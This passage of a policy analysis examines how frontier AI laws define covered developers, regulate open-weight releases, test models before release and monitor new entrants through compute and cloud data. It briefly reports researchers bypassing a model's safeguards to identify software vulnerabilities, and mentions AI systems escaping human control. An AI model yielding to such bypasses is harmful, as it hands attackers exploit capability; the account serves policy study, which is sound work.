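Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the developer rather than the model. In their sample wording, a law would apply to any entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation, where many duties depend on the size of the institution because its products change too fast to regulate one by one.

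A company-level rule can cover risks that a model-level rule misses, such as a developer failing to protect an algorithmic secret or using several smaller models together in a dangerous way. It also avoids disputes about when an updated model becomes a new one. The regulator could require a report every few months on whatever the company is training or using, and another before any major step.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers, evasion would be easy to spot. The second is that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well below the spending threshold. They reply that the leading companies would still need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer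 for the rest.

Their claim that a spending trigger would need less frequent updating is only partly convincing. One billion dollars was about a tenth of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending more than $3 billion a month on compute and infrastructure alone. A fixed spending threshold can therefore fall far behind the frontier in little more than a year, just as a fixed compute threshold can.

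Today the two rules would also cover many of the same companies. With the budget multiplier used earlier, a start-up with no customers that does one 10^26 FLOP run a year would spend about $1.1 billion. If the price of compute halved, its estimated budget would fall to about $550 million, and the spending rule would no longer cover it.

Existing laws combine the approaches. SB 53 covers developers based on the models they train, then regulates company practices such as the security of unreleased weights and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. An article in Lawfare goes further and describes a government-supervised industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, though the government would still have to define who counts as one.

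### Five developers under seven rules

The five developers below are invented, but their figures are consistent with the cost estimates used earlier. Suppose a law aims to cover every developer whose best model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Four of the five have such a model.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly AI research spending | Yearly revenue | Dangerous model? |
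|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | $40 billion | $50 billion | Yes |
| Rich start-up, nothing released | 3 × 10^26 | $3 billion | None | Yes |
| Foreign open-weight lab | 3 × 10^25 | $400 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Small lab using distillation | 4 × 10^24 | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| State project, national language model | 1.5 × 10^26 | $1.5 billion | None | No |

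The next table applies each rule to all five, ignoring jurisdiction. The revenue row shows the higher tier of the California and New York laws.

| Rule | Incumbent | Start-up | Foreign lab | Small lab | State project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly caught** |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly caught** |
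| Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Covered | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly missed** | Exempt |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | Covered | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly missed** | Exempt |
| Over $1 billion of research spending | Covered | Covered | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly missed** | **Wrongly caught** |
| Capability test on released models | Covered | **Wrongly missed** | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
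| Above 10^25 FLOP, with designation and a right to contest | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered once designated | Exempt if it wins |

The capability test and the compute rules miss different developers. The capability test covers the small lab, which no compute or spending rule reaches, but misses the start-up because nobody outside it can test its model. The 10^25 rule does cover the start-up, so a law that applied to any developer meeting either the capability test or the 10^25 rule would cover all five. China's draft export rules combine alternative conditions in a similar way.

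The last row, modelled on the EU system, can correct both of the 10^25 rule's mistakes, but only after someone notices the small lab and the state project argues that it should be exempt. New York's amended act also treats the state project correctly, but only because its definition of "person" is limited to nongovernmental bodies. It would also exempt a state project with a dangerous model.

### Which mistake costs more

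The five cases make the lower threshold look better than it is, because they include only one harmless developer. The power rule used earlier gives about 38 developers that will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but probably fewer than ten will be within a factor of ten of the largest run. Suppose that 15 developers have dangerous models, and that the 10^25 threshold covers 12 of them along with 26 harmless developers, while the frontier-relative threshold covers eight of them and no harmless developers.

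Let c be the harm from wrongly catching a developer and m the harm from wrongly missing one. The total harm from errors is 26c + 3m for the lower threshold and 7m for the frontier-relative one. The lower threshold is better if 26c is less than 4m, so a miss must be more than 6.5 times as harmful as a wrongful catch.

Whether the lower threshold is justified can depend on the duty. Suppose an audit regime costs each company and the regulator $20 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm at each dangerous developer. It would have to prevent more than $130 million to justify applying audits at the lower threshold. A duty to register and report incidents might prevent only $5 million of harm but cost $200,000. Its break-even figure is then $1.3 million, so the lower threshold is easily worth it for that duty.

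These amounts are invented, and nobody has good estimates of m. The calculation also leaves out the risk that an agency with a few expert staff spends its time on 26 harmless companies and overlooks a dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators' time and technical competence to be scarce, which is another reason to impose demanding duties on only a few companies.

### How fast the rule can change

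A legislator can accept a worse initial threshold if someone can correct it quickly. Kumar and Manning found that a fixed threshold covers more new models every year, while a frontier-relative one covers a steady number. Under the counting formula used earlier, with fivefold annual growth and a largest model share of 0.20, a fixed threshold initially set at a tenth of the largest run covers 12 new models a year at first and 36 a year after three years without revision.

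California's process for updating its definitions is slow. A state agency has to recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after SB 53 became law. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would be about 37 times greater by then.

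The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, but has been slow to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April, Bertuzzi wrote, the Commission still had not committed to a change, and the Act's text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

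Setting a threshold is difficult partly because it can have two purposes, which require opposite changes over time. To keep covering only the leading developers, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise about fivefold a year, to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. To keep covering every model with today's dangerous abilities, it would have to fall as algorithms improve, to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years if training becomes three times as efficient each year. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 200.

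The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adopts the first purpose, since it says updates should keep the threshold on the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act goes further by allowing officials only to raise its thresholds, so they could not cover smaller models if capabilities spread to them faster than Congress expects. California's legislators recognised this risk in SB 53, which says models behind the frontier may one day need additional legislation.

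### Designs that tolerate a wrong forecast

A law can use two compute thresholds, since one cannot serve both purposes. A low threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, would require only registration, a contact person and incident reports. Audits and outside testing would apply above a higher threshold, which would be adjusted as the compute used to train frontier models changes. If many more companies enter than expected, the agency receives more registrations, but the number of audits stays manageable.

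The higher threshold should adjust automatically, by a published formula, so that updates don't depend on a busy commission or a divided legislature. Developers need to know before they start training whether the law will apply, so a regulator could announce the threshold each January, using confidential compute reports for the previous year. Public estimates would be too imprecise. For example, the plausible range for Grok 4 would put a tenth of its compute anywhere from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

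A formula based on the single largest run also lets one developer raise the threshold for everyone. Suppose the three leading developers' largest runs are 5 × 10^27, 3 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the leader then completes one of 5 × 10^28. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 5 × 10^27 and exempt the leader's two closest rivals. A threshold set at a tenth of the third developer's largest run would stay at 2 × 10^26. Among the five invented developers, that threshold also covers the start-up and exempts the state project.

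Some duties should begin before training does. SB 53 already treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, but a newcomer then has little to do until it releases the model. The EU's rule is more useful here because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be before the run begins. A run that will reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, for example, does not pass that threshold until day 50. Notice of a newcomer's first large run would therefore give a regulator some weeks or months to prepare.

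Regulators can use designation powers to cover developers that a formula would miss, such as the foreign lab and the small lab, which both fall below the higher threshold. These powers work only if they extend below the compute threshold, as the EU's do. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But this power covers only frontier developers, so the Secretary could not use it to suspend a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

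The regulator will sometimes be wrong too, so a designated company should be able to contest the decision, and the designation should expire unless the regulator renews it. The foreign lab would already have registered under the low threshold, so the regulator would know whom to contact. The regulator would probably learn about the small lab only from its first release, and if that release included the weights, designation could affect only the lab's next model.

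## Writing release rules that also work for unknown developers

Designation comes too late for a lab that has already published its weights, so some duties have to apply before release. A rule can require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, or let the government run its own tests. It can also require the developer to release the model in stages, first to selected organisations such as software maintainers and then to everyone. The strictest option lets the developer sell access but bans publishing the weights.

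### Why open weights need an earlier decision

A developer can still withdraw or fix a closed model after releasing it. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models in one evening, trained a better filter for dangerous requests, and had both models back in use within three weeks. This would not have worked with published weights, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without the developer's filters.

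A test before release is therefore worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that would cause $100 million of harm a month. If the developer can shut the model down after one month, the expected harm is $5 million. If copies stay in use for two years, the expected harm is $120 million. A test that finds the flaw half the time would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm for the closed model and $60 million for the open-weight model. If the test costs $10 million, it is worth running only for the open-weight model.

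### Testing agreements, an executive order and a shutdown

The US began with voluntary testing agreements. CAISI, the government's testing centre, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. The December 2026 list includes 12 developers whose leading model has open weights, and these agreements cover none of them. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but only after anyone could download it.

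On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

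Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of security partners. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

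Anthropic complied but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites an unnamed White House official who said the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate. Anthropic reports that it then trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

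OpenAI's next release suggests that other companies took note. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, saying the government had asked it to. The general launch followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes a company that does not cooperate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Few companies will want to risk refusing, although two cases cannot show that the government would block a company that refused outright.

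### The unpublished framework

The administration presented its framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. The attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

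The known details come from people familiar with the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but one of these people said it defines neither term clearly. It appears not to cover open-weight models, and companies that publish weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", so being left out could hurt them even though it spares them a review.

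A framework worked out with a few known companies does little to prepare anyone else. A start-up that reaches the frontier in 2027 would have to guess what triggers a review and whom to call. Lawfare suggests that passing such a review may depend as much on good relations with the government as on safety, and a newcomer would have had no time to build those relations. Foreign developers have even less reason to cooperate. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese labs do not care about.

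The Atlantic Council article proposes a notice period, a right of appeal and public criteria for restricting a model. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The government could keep the technical details of its tests secret, but a company would know in advance what could get its model restricted.

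A rule that works for unknown developers should also let any developer submit a model, whether or not officials have heard of it. The government should have to answer by a deadline, after which the developer may release the model, since a small company cannot wait indefinitely. The government should also supply secure computers and testing staff to companies that have none. The rule has to distinguish open from closed releases, because a mistakenly expired order is harder to fix when it concerns open weights. The government can issue a new order against a closed model, but a developer can publish weights the day the order expires, and a new order would not retrieve them.

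### Marginal risk

Critics of release restrictions ask what a new model adds to the danger that already exists. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this question into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the extra risk compared with what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their test has six steps:

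1. Name the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Find evidence of how much open-weight models add.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the misuse studies available in 2024 did not give enough evidence to establish the marginal risk. Models have become far more capable since, so regulators need to reassess that risk for each new ability instead of relying on the 2024 conclusion.

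Anthropic used the same reasoning about its closed model in June. It gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers can check it because many of the models are public.

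The comparison works less well when the existing model is closed. An open-weight model that is only as capable as a closed one can still add a lot of risk, because attackers can use it without filters, monitoring or the risk of losing access. The fair comparison is between the open-weight model and what an attacker can get from the closed model despite its safeguards.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 2%, and a rule allows any release that adds less than one percentage point. Ten releases that each add 0.6 points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance to 8%. Comparing the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date would reveal the increase, but a rule based on that comparison would also block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. A regulator can use the risk a release adds to decide whether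 to allow it, and the total increase since the fixed date to decide how much to spend on defences.

### The argument in Washington over Chinese models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 brought this debate to the White House. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. The administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites The New York Times.

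Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that scrutiny of such models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws instead of broad limits on distillation.

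The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, since attackers can breach or misuse them, and that open models help defenders and spread the benefits of AI more widely. Many signatories have money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that people run open models on many kinds of private and regional hardware, and that the buyers of this hardware don't have their own chips to use instead of Nvidia's. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. One was OpenAI, although The New York Times reported that it was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models.

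Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei opposed a ban on open weights, which he said "would not address my most serious national security concerns". He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the claim that openness favours defenders. In an essay for Anthropic, he worried that capable models could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to build even in the best case.

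The administration sided mostly with the letter. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told companies on 4 August that open-weight models would be exempt from testing. By November they were considering a milder measure. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, might have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. This could affect many companies, since the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

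The two sides were partly arguing about different dangers. Restricting American companies' use of Chinese models could reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers and might punish distillation. It would barely affect hackers, who can download the weights anyway. A testing law like the one Amodei proposes would address misuse, but only for developers that the United States can compel. If a Reflection model failed the tests, Reflection would have to delay it, but Moonshot could still publish an equivalent model. The law would still reduce risk if the American model would have been the first with a dangerous ability, but not if attackers could already download a Chinese model with that ability.

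### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers use similar reasoning in their own policies. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it adjust its safeguards after a rival's risky release, but only if it first confirms that the risk has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, and judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the rival.

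The clause makes some sense, because a safeguard that blocks an ability attackers can already get elsewhere stops few attacks and annoys legitimate users. But it also lets one careless company lead several careful ones to weaken their safeguards. Suppose each of several careful labs has a 2% chance of dropping an important safeguard in a year for its own reasons. Suppose also that each new entrant has a 10% chance of releasing a comparable model without that safeguard, and that if any entrant does, each careful lab has a 50% chance of dropping it too.

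| New entrants | Chance that at least one is careless | Chance that a given careful lab drops its safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 11% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% |

With ten entrants, almost all of the careful lab's risk comes from companies that it does not control and may never have heard of.

A large company that relaxes its safeguards to match a careless entrant can do harm even if the two models are equally capable. The larger company has many more users, and its product may be easier to use in an attack. The entrant might also restore its safeguards a week later, after its rivals have dropped theirs. A regulator could limit the damage by letting a company relax its safeguards only after an independent test shows that the two models match on the specific ability. The exception should cover only that ability and end if the entrant withdraws its model. It should not extend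 to publishing weights unless the entrant has published its own, because a developer cannot undo publication.

A developer can also keep a safeguard that its rivals lack. Anthropic argued that the abilities exposed by the Fable 5 bypass were widely available, but it still blocked the technique. The government was keeping its product off the market at the time, so we can infer little from this about what Anthropic would have done without that pressure.

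### The adaptation buffer

A release rule can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly see that an ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by controlling chips, weights and safeguards.

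Toner objects that any given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, soon becomes cheap to reproduce. Controls on it then have to cover ever smaller computers, so they become more intrusive and less effective each year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling how AI spreads becomes harder as the number of developers grows. It recommends that societies also work to reduce the harm that a widely available ability can do.

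Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of an ability, and forecasters can lengthen it by seeing the ability coming sooner. Toner supports both but admits that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or someone finds a technique that makes already published models much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people. Better security at a power company would not adequately defend against a highly capable AI system that humans had lost control of.

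### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. The table compares this lag with the time some defences take. The figures for government systems are deadlines from the June executive order and a 2021 directive by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, so they show what officials thought feasible, not how long the work took. The last two rows are rough estimates.

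| Task | Time | Finished in 4 months? | Finished in 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a newly listed flaw in federal systems | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Set up a centre to coordinate AI-found flaws | 1 month | Yes | Yes |
| Clear older known flaws from federal systems | 6 months | No | Yes |
| Develop and authorise a vaccine, at Covid-19 speed | 11 months | No | No |
| Rework security at small hospitals and utilities | 1–3 years | No | No |
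| Replace old industrial control equipment | 5 years or more | No | No |

The buffer therefore gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in software that has an active maintainer and updates automatically, but not to rebuild organisations or equipment. Even a quick fix protects only users who have installed it, and GLM-5.3 can already turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users receive the update. The lag may be different in biology, but it would have to be much longer than in hacking to allow time for a new vaccine.

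### When to start the clock

The latest safe starting date for a defence follows from the lag:

latest start = date of the first closed release + lag − time needed

The next table includes one month for organising the work in the time needed.

| Time needed | Latest start with a 4-month lag | Latest start with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month after release | 4 months after release |
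| 7 months (older flaws) | 3 months before release | Day of release |
| 12 months (vaccine) | 8 months before release | 5 months before release |
| 3 years (small hospitals and utilities) | 32 months before release | 29 months before release |

Defenders should plan for the four-month lag, because they cannot make up lost time if the open-weight model arrives early. With that lag, starting the clock on release day leaves them three months short of the time they need to clear older flaws. The executive order's 30 days of government access would recover only one of those months, and only if officials told defenders what they had found.

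When defenders need several months to prepare for a new ability, they should be able to start when a developer's own tests first show it. A rule could require any developer, including one that no regulator has heard of, to give confidential notice within two weeks of such a result. Anthropic was already holding back its Mythos model in February 2026 but didn't announce it until April. Z.ai published the comparable GLM-5.3 in August, so notice in February would have given defenders about six months instead of four.

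Work that takes a year or more has to start from a forecast, because test results come too late. The forecast might be based on a series of models whose scores on a biology test are approaching a dangerous level. Toner thought it was already time to start such work for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

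The same notice can determine when a developer may publish weights. If defenders need seven months, a developer would have to wait until seven months after anyone first gives notice of the ability. If the first notice came on 1 January, a start-up whose open-weight model was ready on 1 May would wait until 1 August, and one whose model was ready in September would not have to wait. A start-up that was the first to find the ability would wait the full seven months.

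A three-month wait is a big disadvantage in a field where the median leading model stays on top for about seven weeks. A developer could avoid the wait by removing the dangerous ability and showing that users cannot easily restore it. Tencent and Moonshot attempted the first step in November by reducing their new models' hacking abilities before publishing them.

The wait would also have to end early if someone else published weights with the same ability, since waiting longer would no longer keep that ability from attackers. One careless entrant could therefore still end the delay for everyone, though only for that ability. American law could not make Moonshot or Z.ai wait, so defenders should plan for a four-month lag even if every American developer follows the rule.

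## Monitoring for developers who are not yet on the list

Because the lag is only four months, defenders need as much warning as possible, so a regulator should try to notice a new developer before its first strong release. Most newcomers show signs well before then. They recruit known researchers, raise money, sign contracts for chips and sometimes build data centres. A regulator can list possible entrants and update the probability that each will enter as these signs appear.

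### The signs, from earliest to latest

Much of the data is public. Epoch AI maintains a database of AI companies' revenue, funding, staff and compute, last updated on 23 November 2026. It also archives job postings daily, but only for Anthropic and OpenAI, so a regulator would have to collect newcomers' postings itself. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that data centers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation.

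Each warning time below is the time from when the sign appears to the company's first competitive model, except for construction, where it is the time until the site starts operating. The hiring figure is a guess.

| Sign | Where to look | Typical warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior departures and funding | News, company registers, Epoch AI's company data | Under 1 year to 3 years | None of the 29 neolabs counted earlier is known to have reached the frontier |
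| Hiring | Job postings | 6–18 months | Vacancies can stay unfilled, and some labs need few staff |
| Chip orders and cloud contracts | Stock-market filings, suppliers' announcements | Longer than for construction if the site is new, a few months if the chips already exist | The company may cancel, or use the chips to serve customers |
| Data-centre construction | Satellite images, permits, Epoch AI's site data | 1–3.6 years | The builder may rent the site to another developer |
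| Notices to regulators | The EU's AI Office | Weeks to months | Efficient models can stay below the threshold |
| Benchmark results | Epoch AI's index, Artificial Analysis | None, or a few weeks if the weights follow later | Developers tune models to public tests |
| Weight downloads | Hugging Face | None | A popular model may be an adapted version of someone else's |

The earliest signs are also the least reliable. Funding barely distinguishes one neolab from another, because nearly all of them have raised money. Established companies such as Xiaomi may show neither of the first two signs.

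Suppliers' filings sometimes describe a customer without naming it. Nvidia's annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. Epoch AI concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. A newcomer would have to be very large before a supplier mentioned it this way.

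Download counts show how widely a model has spread but reveal little about how its developer trained it. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the platform in May 2026 and found that developers seldom disclosed their training hardware.

### How Epoch AI measures data centres and chip use

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimates their capacity, often from the cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so most large sites need rows of chillers or cooling towers that a satellite can photograph. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans, and calculates

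IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting.

Suppose an image shows 50 chillers of 2.4 megawatts each, and the overhead factor is 1.2. The IT power is 50 × 2.4 / 1.2, or 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's figure for a recent mix of Nvidia chips is about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the site could hold about 94,500 H100-equivalents.

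Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 megawatts means 71 to 140. The cooling model alone could be wrong by a factor of two, although Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. It therefore compares several sources where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

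Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It may miss sites below 100 megawatts, the size of the one in the example. In 100 days, at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, that site could train a model with about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A newcomer could therefore have enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold without appearing in the database.

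Knowing a site's capacity also doesn't always reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's record *Google Omaha* covers a Nebraska site with about 199,000 H100-equivalents. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

To estimate how much compute a lab uses, Epoch AI needs information about the company as well as the site. For OpenAI, it takes the power capacity the company disclosed and converts each year's growth into chips, using the mix Nvidia sold at about that time. As a check, it divides OpenAI's cloud spending by the price of a chip-hour. For the end of 2025, the first method gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the second gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, they give 384,000 and 506,000, a difference of about a third.

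These estimates cover only five established labs. For a newcomer, the forecaster needs a disclosed bill or contract, such as Reflection's monthly payment to SpaceXAI.

### Asking cloud providers about their largest customers

A cloud provider already knows which customers rent enough chips for a frontier training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use this knowledge much as they use banks' records to detect money laundering. Providers would verify the identity of these customers, record their compute use and check the records against what the customers report. A provider could also refuse service to a developer that had not met its legal duties.

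The provider can begin by using its billing records to put a rough limit on how much compute a customer used. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation rate. Heim and colleagues say a 10^26 FLOP run needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak. But the H100's peak 16-bit speed implies that about 38,000 would be enough, so a provider should start checking customers well below 60,000.

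This calculation does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones or served users. Providers can often tell which from power use and the traffic between chips, without reading the customer's code or data. In one set of experiments, classifiers using these measurements distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large workloads, ten of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier mislabels 5% of the frontier runs and 5% of the other workloads. On average it flags 9.5 of the frontier runs and 49.5 of the other workloads, so about five in six flags are false. The proposal therefore also asks customers to declare what they are doing and providers to follow up when the classification is uncertain.

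Without access to a customer's code or data, providers currently can't verify finer details, such as which training data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Security features in newer chips might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. The scheme would also have to cover companies that train in their own data centres. It would need common standards across providers and countries, because no single provider sees all of a developer's compute.

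### What companies must report in December 2026

The United States has not adopted the full scheme. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* explains that providers would have had 15 days to report details such as the compute used, the expected dates and the security of the weights. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the rule as a proposal.

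A newer rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), works through chip suppliers instead. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit. Those chips would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

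Suppliers must ask the data centre how it checks its own customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

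Neither US rule would reveal an American start-up that trains its model in Texas. The next table adds the European and state duties described earlier.

| Duty | Who must act | Status | Would it reveal a new American start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice of a run above 10^25 FLOP | Developer | In force | Yes, if it plans to offer the model in Europe |
| California's model and incident reports | Developer above 10^26 FLOP | In force | Usually not until release |
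| New York's ownership statement | Large developer | From 1 January 2027 | Not until its yearly revenue passes $500 million |
| US remote-access rule | Chip supplier, foreign data centre | In force | No, it excludes data centres in the US |
| US cloud customer identification | Cloud provider | Proposed in 2024 | No, it covers foreign customers |

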